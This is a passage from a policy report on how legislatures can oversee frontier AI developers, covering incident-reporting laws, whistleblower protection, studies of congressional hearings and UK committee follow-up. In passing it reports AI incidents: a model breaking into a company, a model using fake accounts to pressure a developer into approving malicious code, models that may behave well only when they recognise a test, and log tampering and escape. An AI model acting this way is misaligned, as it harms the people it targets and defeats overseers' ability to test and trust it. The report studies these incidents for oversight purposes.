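A deadline that runs from discovery also does not help when the developer does not notice the failure. One of Anthropic's three incidents, in which the model broke into another company, went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic could have reported it to California in the summer, long after the break-in, and still met the deadline.

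SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is trivial compared with what a company can earn from a frontier model, though the damage to its reputation might be greater.

New York's law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, resembles California's but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that one has occurred. The office it creates will publish annual reports, which should help legislators spot trends but will be of little use to a member investigating what happened last month.

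The EU has the strongest powers of access. Developers of the riskiest general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents and test a model itself, and it can fine a company that refuses. But its officials must protect trade secrets. Members of the European Parliament can question the Commission about its findings, but they would again be asking for a summary from a respondent that knows more than they do.

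An auditor, unlike an evaluator, mainly checks whether a company followed a set of rules. Six of the companies that signed an accord at the White House on 29 September 2026 promised in it to hire outside auditors: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Reuters reported on 3 December that they must do so by the end of the month, and that minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will therefore choose their auditors before the minimum standards are settled.

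The accord is a set of voluntary commitments to the president, so it gives Congress no right to the auditors' reports. But a congressional committee could subpoena a report from the company. The committee should also ask for the auditor's instructions, because an auditor who was asked a narrow question may report no problems without having examined the incidents that concern the committee's members.

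Britain has no comparable duties. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill mainly covers the defences of essential services such as health, energy and transport. It might lead to more reports from the victims of an AI agent, but probably not to reports of failures inside a developer's own network.

A British committee can still benefit from other jurisdictions' rules by asking each developer for copies of what it has filed with the authorities in California and the EU. The developer may refuse, but it can't claim that the documents don't exist or would take months to prepare.

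### Protection for whistleblowers

Employees can tell a legislature why their employer made a decision, which system cards and incident reports often omit. A current employee would risk more by doing so than the former insiders who testified to MPs in October 2026.

Employers can discourage former staff from speaking as well. Until May 2024, OpenAI used exit agreements under which departing employees could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. It dropped the terms after they became public.

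SB 53 protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act. It covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who found a worrying log might not be covered. The protection applies to reports made to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, and certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. The act does not protect reports to legislators, though from 2027 they will receive an anonymised annual summary of the reports that reach the attorney general.

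An older Californian law does protect employees who testify to a public body holding an inquiry. But the employee must reasonably believe that the testimony reveals a breach of the law, and a company can take serious risks with a frontier model without breaking the law. The federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act has a similar limit. It protects staff of listed companies who tell a member of Congress about suspected fraud against shareholders, so it could cover an employee who thought a listed developer had misled investors about safety, but not one who only thought a model was dangerous.

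The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which the Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would fill much of this gap. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who tell regulators or Congress about AI security vulnerabilities or dangers to public safety, and would stop employers from using contracts to remove that protection. An employee could then bring a document to a committee without first having to work out which law the company had broken.

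The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects people who report breaches to their employers or the authorities, and allows public disclosure in limited circumstances.

British employment law protects workers who reveal a danger to health or safety, provided they tell someone the law recognises for that purpose. Members of the House of Commons have been recognised since 2014, but only for matters that the official list assigns to a regulator. Frontier AI safety has no regulator, so an employee who took a worrying evaluation to an MP could not be sure of protection.

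Giving evidence to a parliamentary committee is safer, because an 1892 law makes it an offence to punish someone for testifying, and parliamentary privilege stops a British court from treating the testimony as a breach of contract. A court in California could still treat it as one. A committee that wants to hear from an engineer at a company's American headquarters should get legal advice on the engineer's position before sending the invitation.

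### When the developer does not know

Better access and braver witnesses would help a committee learn what a developer knows, but they would help less with the many questions about frontier AI that nobody can answer. METR writes that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. If the committee received all the redacted evidence, members would understand the dispute better but might still not know how fast AI was accelerating research.

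The same problem affects tests of how models behave. In the incident that the AI Security Institute reported in the summer, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. The institute and Anthropic both found that newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) explains that the two organisations disagreed about why. Better training might have made the newer models less willing to attack, or those models might have been better at recognising a test.

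If training explains the difference, the newer models should also behave better in ordinary use, but if they were merely recognising tests, they might behave worse when they believe nobody is testing them. A minister could therefore truthfully tell the House that newer models attacked less often in tests, and members still wouldn't know whether the public was any safer.

Asking the model does not resolve this. In an investigation published in October 2026, the institute replayed the scenario and told Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked just as often, although it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful.

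Some staff at AI developers are open about how much they do not know. Jones reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent and wrote that "we do not yet have a plan" for aligning superintelligence. This is more candid than most corporate testimony, but a committee cannot check such a probability against a log, and another expert could sincerely give a very different number.

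Members can get more from such witnesses by asking for predictions that a later test could prove wrong. Before the next version of a model is ready, a committee could ask Anthropic and the institute how often they expect it to attack in the replayed scenario, and how much that rate would rise if the testers removed every clue that it was a test. Suppose Anthropic honestly predicts 1 attack in 100 runs with or without the clues, but the institute then finds 1 with them and 20 without them. The committee would still have good reason to give less weight to Anthropic's assurances about how the model behaves outside the laboratory.

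## Follow-up and whether oversight changes behaviour

Predictions and promises to fix problems are useful to a committee only if somebody later checks them. Oversight also has to change something, which is the last of the four tests of whether it is meaningful. Most researchers have studied when legislatures hold hearings, because it is much harder to work out what an agency would have done without congressional oversight. Two large American studies of the effects of hearings both find that they help, but differ widely on how much.

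### 14,431 criticisms of federal agencies

In *Congress in the Administrative State* (2017), Feinstein collected 14,431 "infractions", or criticisms of federal agencies between 1991 and 2012 that Congress might have taken up. They came from inspectors general (the agencies' internal watchdogs), the Government Accountability Office's lists of top challenges, and editorials in *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal*. He coded each one by agency and by one of 42 subjects. He then checked whether a committee held a hearing on that agency and subject within 12 months, and whether the same agency and subject came up again in the following year.

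Comparing infractions with and without hearings would be misleading, because some problems are easier to fix than others. In January 2002 an inspector general criticised the US road safety agency's work on a new tyre safety law, and a House subcommittee held a hearing the next month. Members attacked the agency for not building a database of defects, and it finished the first phase nine months later. They also attacked its delay in issuing a rule on tyre-pressure warnings, but the agency still had no valid rule in September 2004. Members ignored a recommendation that the agency's analysts check each other's work, which was probably the easiest of the three changes to make, and the agency adopted it anyway.

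Feinstein therefore matched each of the 5,202 infractions that led to a hearing with one that did not. Both infractions in a pair concerned the same subject and fell in the same two-year Congress. He also made them as similar as possible on nine other factors, such as the political distance between the agency, the committee and the full chamber, and how often newspapers had criticised the agency over the problem.

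Infractions recurred 40.9 per cent of the time without a hearing and 33.3 per cent of the time with one, a difference of 7.6 percentage points, or about 18.5 per cent of the higher rate. Congress would have to hold hearings on about 13 infractions to prevent one from recurring. At that rate, hearings prevented about 18 recurrences a year. Feinstein's figure is 47, which is hard to reconcile with his percentages.

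Matching adjusts only for differences a researcher can measure. Suppose hearings have no effect, and easy problems recur 20 per cent of the time and hard ones 60 per cent. If 67 per cent of the infractions with hearings were easy, compared with 48 per cent of the others, the recurrence rates would be 33 and 41 per cent, almost exactly what Feinstein found. Members who like to claim credit might well choose problems that an agency is about to solve. But they might also choose the most stubborn ones, in which case the true effect would be larger than 18.5 per cent. Feinstein acknowledges that he could not measure everything that might matter, including how much donors or interest groups cared about a problem.

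His measure of recurrence is also rough. A second criticism with the same codes may concern a different failure, and editorial writers may drop a subject because they have lost interest. On the other hand, an agency may fix a problem to avoid a hearing, which the study would not count as an effect of oversight.

The estimated reduction was 14.6 per cent for the most politically sensitive infractions, which include disputes over new rules and over how agencies treat the industries they regulate. The 95 per cent confidence interval is roughly from a 31 per cent reduction to a 2 per cent increase. Most arguments about how a government supervises AI developers would belong in this group, where the evidence is weakest.

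### Improper federal payments

*Efficacy of Congressional Oversight* (Ban and Hill, 2025) examines improper payments, a failing that both parties want to reduce. These are payments that an agency should not have made or made in the wrong amount, such as a Medicare payment for a powered wheelchair without proper authorisation. They totalled $247 billion in the 2022 fiscal year. Agencies estimate the share of their payments that are improper by auditing a sample, so researchers can compare the rate between agencies and over time.

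Congress held about 80 hearings on the subject between 2000 and 2021. Ban and Hill tracked each agency's rate after its officials testified. They adjusted for lasting differences between agencies and for anything that affected all agencies in a given year. The estimates below come from an earlier draft, Ban and Hill (2023), and the confidence intervals were calculated from its standard errors.

| | Change in the improper payment rate (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
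|---|---|---|
| Each year after a hearing, whole agencies | −0.10 | −0.17 to −0.03 |
| Each year after a hearing, individual programmes | −0.17 | −0.27 to −0.07 |
| Year of the hearing, whole agencies | +0.58 | −0.38 to +1.54 |
| Year of the hearing, individual programmes | +1.34 | −0.68 to +3.36 |

Suppose an agency pays out $100 billion a year and 5.9 per cent of it is improper, the average rate across audited programmes in 2021. A fall of 0.10 percentage points a year would reduce improper payments by $100 million in the first year after the hearing, $200 million in the second and $300 million in the third. This is an excellent return on one hearing, even though agencies recover around half of improper payments anyway, but it is small beside the agency's total of $5.9 billion. The average rate was 4.0 per cent in 2005, so it rose despite the hearings and several new laws. Ban and Hill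 conclude that Congress's power to control agencies through oversight is limited.

The rates may have risen in the year of the hearing because officials started looking harder for errors. Ban and Hill favour this explanation after reading the transcripts, though the estimates are too imprecise to show that the rates rose. A committee on frontier AI should expect the same problem, because a developer that searches its logs properly for the first time will probably report more incidents. Members who judged their inquiry by the number of incidents would then think it had failed. Members should ask the developer to run the same search on the previous year's logs before comparing the two years.

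Selection could affect these results too. The main estimate depends on the number of years since an agency's last hearing. If committees stop holding hearings on an agency because its payments are improving, the improvement explains the lack of hearings, not the reverse. Ban and Hill found that earlier changes in the rate did not predict hearings, which makes this less likely. Their model also restarts the count of years at each new hearing, so it cannot show whether repeated hearings have a cumulative effect.

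Ban and Hill also looked at other tools. Members' letters to agencies rarely mentioned improper payments, so letters could not explain the decline. Appropriations committees' reports, new laws and presidential orders had small and inconsistent effects. The weak result for laws is somewhat uncertain, because it is hard to separate the effect of a law that covers every agency from the effects of other events that year.

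### Why the two estimates differ

A fall of 0.17 percentage points from a rate of 5.9 per cent is a reduction of about 3 per cent a year, far below Feinstein's 18.5 per cent. Part of the difference probably comes from what the two studies measured. An agency that solves half of a problem may drop off an inspector general's list, in which case Feinstein would count the problem as gone, while Ban and Hill would record that half of it remained.

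Improper payments are also unusually hard to eliminate, because they depend partly on fraudsters, contractors and applicants who send the wrong documents. Many of the infractions Feinstein studied were things officials could change themselves. The studies overlap only from 2000 to 2012. Feinstein compared infractions with similar ones that Congress ignored, while Ban and Hill mainly compared agencies with their own past.

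Both results could therefore be right if hearings work best on problems that the respondent can fix by deciding to. For example, a developer can quickly start giving the government the dates of its tests, but it can't work out why a model tampered with its logs just by deciding to. Neither study covers private companies, so this is only a guess about how developers would respond.

### Select committees' recommendations

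The best British evidence comes from Meghan Benton and Meg Russell, who studied seven Commons select committees between 1997 and 2010. They traced what happened to the committees' recommendations and interviewed many of the people involved. The government accepted about 40 per cent of recommendations at least in part and implemented a similar share. About a third of the recommendations for significant policy changes succeeded.

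These figures don't show that the committees caused the changes, since ministers may have been planning some of them already. A committee could also raise its success rate by asking for very little. Benton and Russell regarded acceptance as an imperfect measure because it also misses much of a committee's influence. Committees contribute evidence to debates, bring neglected subjects to ministers' attention and expose mistakes.

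Benton and Russell thought fear was probably the most important influence. Officials who expect to explain a decision to a committee take more care over it, so the committee may have its greatest effect on decisions it never examines. Avoided mistakes are hard to measure, and people who work with committees may overestimate how many there are. Fear could plausibly influence a frontier developer too, if its managers expect someone to ask about an internal test and notice a bad answer.

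### Investigations and presidential approval

Hearings can also change behaviour by damaging a politician's reputation. Douglas Kriner and Eric Schickler compared more than 3,500 investigative hearings with over 50 years of opinion polls. They found that 20 extra days of hearings in a month reduced the president's approval rating by about 2.5 percentage points. Ban and Hill point out that this gives a president a reason to change how agencies behave.

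Investigations often follow scandals that would have made a president less popular anyway, so Kriner and Schickler also ran a survey experiment. Charges of misconduct did more damage when they were attributed to a congressional committee than when the same charges lacked that attribution.

If the same is true of companies, a committee could make a developer take an outside researcher's criticism more seriously by repeating it. A company about to sell shares might be especially sensitive to such criticism. But a developer depends on customers rather than voters, and many customers may care more about how good its model is than about what a committee thinks of its managers.

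### When legislatures investigate

Party politics, as well as importance, affects which subjects committees investigate. Kriner and Schickler found that the House investigates the executive much more when the president and the House majority belong to different parties, and that this pattern is weaker in the Senate. Other researchers have found a burst of hearings just after one party takes control of both branches, when its members examine the previous administration.

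Committees may also stay silent, according to Feinstein, because a hearing could lead to a law they don't want. A committee can hold a hearing, but if the agency ignores the committee, only Congress as a whole can legislate. Suppose a committee wants light rules for AI developers, while most of Congress wants strict ones. The committee might dislike how an agency tests models but avoid a hearing on it, because the publicity could lead Congress to pass a stricter law. Feinstein found that committees held fewer hearings when they were politically further from their parent chamber.

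His remedies are to make committees more representative and to let several committees oversee the same agency, so that another can act if one stays quiet. But having many overseers can weaken control. Joshua Clinton, David Lewis and Jennifer Selin surveyed senior American officials and found that the more committees an agency answered to, the less influence Congress had over it relative to the White House.

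Several British committees are examining AI, including at least three in the Lords. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses, held ten evidence sessions for its own inquiry. This overlap makes it less likely that all of them will overlook a problem, but they should agree which one will follow up each promise.

Hearings also need staff. House committees employed about 1,900 people in 1979 and fewer than 1,300 by 2015. Yet Feinstein found that critical hearings had become much more common over a generation, reaching a median of 221 a year in the House and 82 in the Senate. With fewer people handling more hearings, staff presumably have less time to prepare for each one or to check afterwards whether anything changed.

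### What oversight costs the people who answer

The US Department of Homeland Security has answered to more than 100 committees and subcommittees. In 2009, by its own count, it answered 11,680 letters, gave 2,058 briefings and sent 232 witnesses to 166 hearings. It estimated that this work took 66 years of staff time and cost about $10 million. That is small for a department of its size, but similar demands would be a much heavier burden for an organisation like the AI Security Institute, because the few people who can explain a test are often the ones who should be running the next one.

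There is much less evidence on how oversight affects morale. Public blame could plausibly drive skilled people out, and the institute's staff could probably earn more at the companies they test. Blame could also make people less candid. The institute voluntarily reported the July incident in which its agent attacked a real software project. If members blame the researchers who write such a report, the next team will have a reason to write less down. Members can avoid this by questioning managers about the decisions that led to a failure, and by giving the institute credit for reporting early and completely.

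### How to follow up

The tyre safety case is a good model because members of Congress never had to rely on the agency's own account. Congress put deadlines in a law, an inspector general reported that the agency had missed them, and members held a hearing within weeks. More than two years later, the inspector general established what the agency had and had not finished.

Britain's Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, has a similar system. The Treasury publishes a reply to each of its recommendations with a target date, and then publishes progress reports. The Government Accountability Office keeps checking its own recommendations for years, and reports that agencies carry out between 70 and 80 per cent within four years. These bodies have permanent staff for the work. A select committee with a small team could keep a simple table of promises, like this one for early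 December 2026:

| Promise or request | Due | How the committee can check |
|---|---|---|
| The government will publish a National Cyber Action Plan | 9 December | Look for it on the day |
| Anthropic should provide METR's unredacted report in confidence (requested) | 11 December | Ask METR whether the copy is complete |
| The AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards | Before the G20 meets in Miami | Look for requirements that a company could fail |
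| The government will amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to commit to a review of whether the bill should cover government services | No date given | Ask the minister for a date, then read the amendment |
| The Prime Minister will speak to Sam Altman about AI risks | "In the coming days" | Ask for the date and the subjects discussed |

*We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published by the Prime Minister's Office on 30 November, sets out the government's promises. One is to amend the bill so that it commits ministers to hold a review. The government could keep that promise and still leave government services outside the new rules. A committee should record exactly what the minister promised, or it may later accuse him of breaking a promise he never made.

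A deadline works only if missing it has a consequence. Onwurah warned in her letter, published by the House of Commons, that she intended to publish Narayan's reply, but her questions about the Hugging Face incident apparently still have no published answer. Another letter would set a new deadline that the minister could also miss without consequence. Her committee could instead publish a list of the unanswered questions and invite him to a session devoted to them.

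Recalling a witness is most useful when the committee asks again about a specific statement. In the spring, members could bring back the officials who admitted in October that ministers were undecided, and ask which decisions ministers have made since, when they made them, and which they have postponed. If members asked for a general update instead, the officials could talk only about the subjects on which they have made progress.

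Committees can also time their work around spending decisions and bills. The Prime Minister's Office reports that the autumn Budget provided another £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. Members could ask how much will go to testing models and what the institute will do with it. The Commons rarely changes the government's spending plans, but a published breakdown would give members figures to check next year. Congress has more power over budgets and can withhold money until an agency produces a report.

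The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which requires the organisations it covers to report serious cyber-attacks within 24 hours, gives British members a more immediate opportunity. In October the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee undertook to use the evidence it hears, including on how companies report incidents, to assess the bill's protections. Members could propose an amendment extending the reporting duty to AI developers. Ministers would then have to explain why the law should require reports of attacks on a hospital but not of a model's escape, even if the clerks ruled that the amendment fell outside the bill's subject or the government defeated it.

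### The business committee's ten gaps

In its report of 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made recommendations on each of the ten gaps. It also called on the government to publish a strategy showing how existing, proposed and new laws would work together. It argued that five approaches may be needed at once: targeted rules for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention on AI safety. Part of its case is that people will not adopt AI if they do not trust it, and that Britain will then lose much of the growth ministers want from it.

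Twelve days later the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, set out four principles for an international agreement. The table compares them with the gaps. Some matches are loose, because a principle can be much broader than a law.

| Gap identified by the committee | What the government offered on 30 November |
|---|---|
| Definitions of harm and acceptable risk | Nothing specific |
| Legal power to access models | Voluntary testing by the AI Security Institute |
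| Independent verification of safety claims | A principle that independent experts can check how developers manage risks |
| Controls on internal use, training and containment | A principle that people can tell when AI goes wrong and step in |
| Evidence of safety before release | Nothing specific |
| A duty to report incidents | A principle that developers report incidents quickly |
| Power to restrict or halt deployment | Nothing specific |
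| Safeguards for irreversible releases, such as models that anyone can download and copy | A principle that AI stays out of the hands of bad actors |
| Liability and redress | Nothing specific |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Nothing specific |

Burnham's principles touch on about half of the gaps, but he did not announce a law on frontier AI that would close any of them. The government created a cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham, so decisions may come faster. Burnham also sent a letter on AI to the Liaison Committee, which consists mainly of select committee chairs, and the government published it that evening (Burnham, 2026, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI*).

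By convention, the government replies to a select committee's report within two months, so its reply is due around 18 January 2027. The committee should classify each recommendation as accepted, accepted in part, rejected or unanswered, and should not count "we will consider this carefully" as partial acceptance. A year later, it should check what the government has done. If ministers accept four recommendations in ten, the committee will have done about as well as those Benton and Russell studied.

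It will be harder to tell whether the report caused any of the changes. Burnham's principles echo many of the committee's, as Byrne told him, so the report may have influenced him. But Burnham attributed his announcement to advice from the AI Security Institute and conversations with other leaders and AI companies, some of whose staff had told him that governments needed to intervene. He also said that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

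The best evidence of the committee's influence would be the government adopting a policy that few others had requested. Many people had already called for incident reporting and independent testing, so the committee could not claim much credit if the government adopted them. A legal definition of acceptable risk based on the committee's proposal would be stronger evidence. The committee could also ask ministers which of the policies in their January reply they had decided on before 18 November. Ministers often claim to have planned a policy all along, but that would be hard to reconcile with the officials' evidence in October.

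### A late reply on human rights

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026, called for a dedicated AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses of AI. The committee found that developers were too free to pass legal liability to the organisations that use their systems, and it recommended placing responsibility on whoever is best able to prevent harm. Its main concerns were discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get a remedy, for example when software wrongly flags a worker for disciplinary action.

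The government missed its 14 November deadline to respond. In Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), campaigners and academics complained to Burnham about the lack of a reply. The text dates from mid-November, so it shows that the reply was late but not how late. The group posted the letter online on 1 December, presumably still unaware of any reply.

A few weeks' delay is not unusual, and a new administration had taken office while the committee was finishing its work. Ministers may also want to answer both committees together, because each has asked for legislation. But the business committee now has good reason to ask in December whether its own reply will arrive on time. The two committees could agree on a joint list of what an AI bill should contain. Otherwise, ministers could cite the differences between a bill about discrimination and one about escaping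 models as a reason to delay both.

### Leverage over a foreign developer

Feinstein argues that hearings influence American agencies largely because Congress might legislate if the agencies do not improve. A British committee cannot make that threat convincingly without the government's support. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported in October that ministers were struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should cover. A developer that reads such reports has little reason to change its behaviour now to avoid a British law.

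If ministers did agree, their most useful threat would be to restrict a laboratory's access to British customers. Parliament cannot directly regulate a laboratory in California, but it can set conditions for selling a model in Britain. The EU sets similar conditions and can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

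The strength of this threat depends on what the law demands. Suppose a developer makes £1 billion a year from British customers. It would accept an incident-reporting duty that costs £5 million a year, but it would probably leave the country before disclosing research secrets that it values at £3 billion. If the EU made the same demand and the developer earned £5 billion there, the developer would have much more to lose by refusing. This is the practical argument for the convention the business committee wants, and for Burnham's plan to negotiate an agreement through the G20. The American government might also retaliate against British rules that mainly affect American companies.

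Some models would be hard to reach this way. A developer loses no British sales by keeping a model for internal use, as OpenAI did with the main attacker in July, or by offering it only to American organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. Parliament could partly close this gap by requiring any company that sells a model in Britain to report incidents involving all of its models, including unreleased ones. The company might still conceal an incident, but it would risk its existing British business as well as sales of a future product.

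Ministers can also act without a new law by making incident reports and early access for the AI Security Institute conditions of government contracts with AI developers. A select committee cannot impose such conditions, but it can ask every department which AI companies it pays, how much, and what safety information each contract requires.
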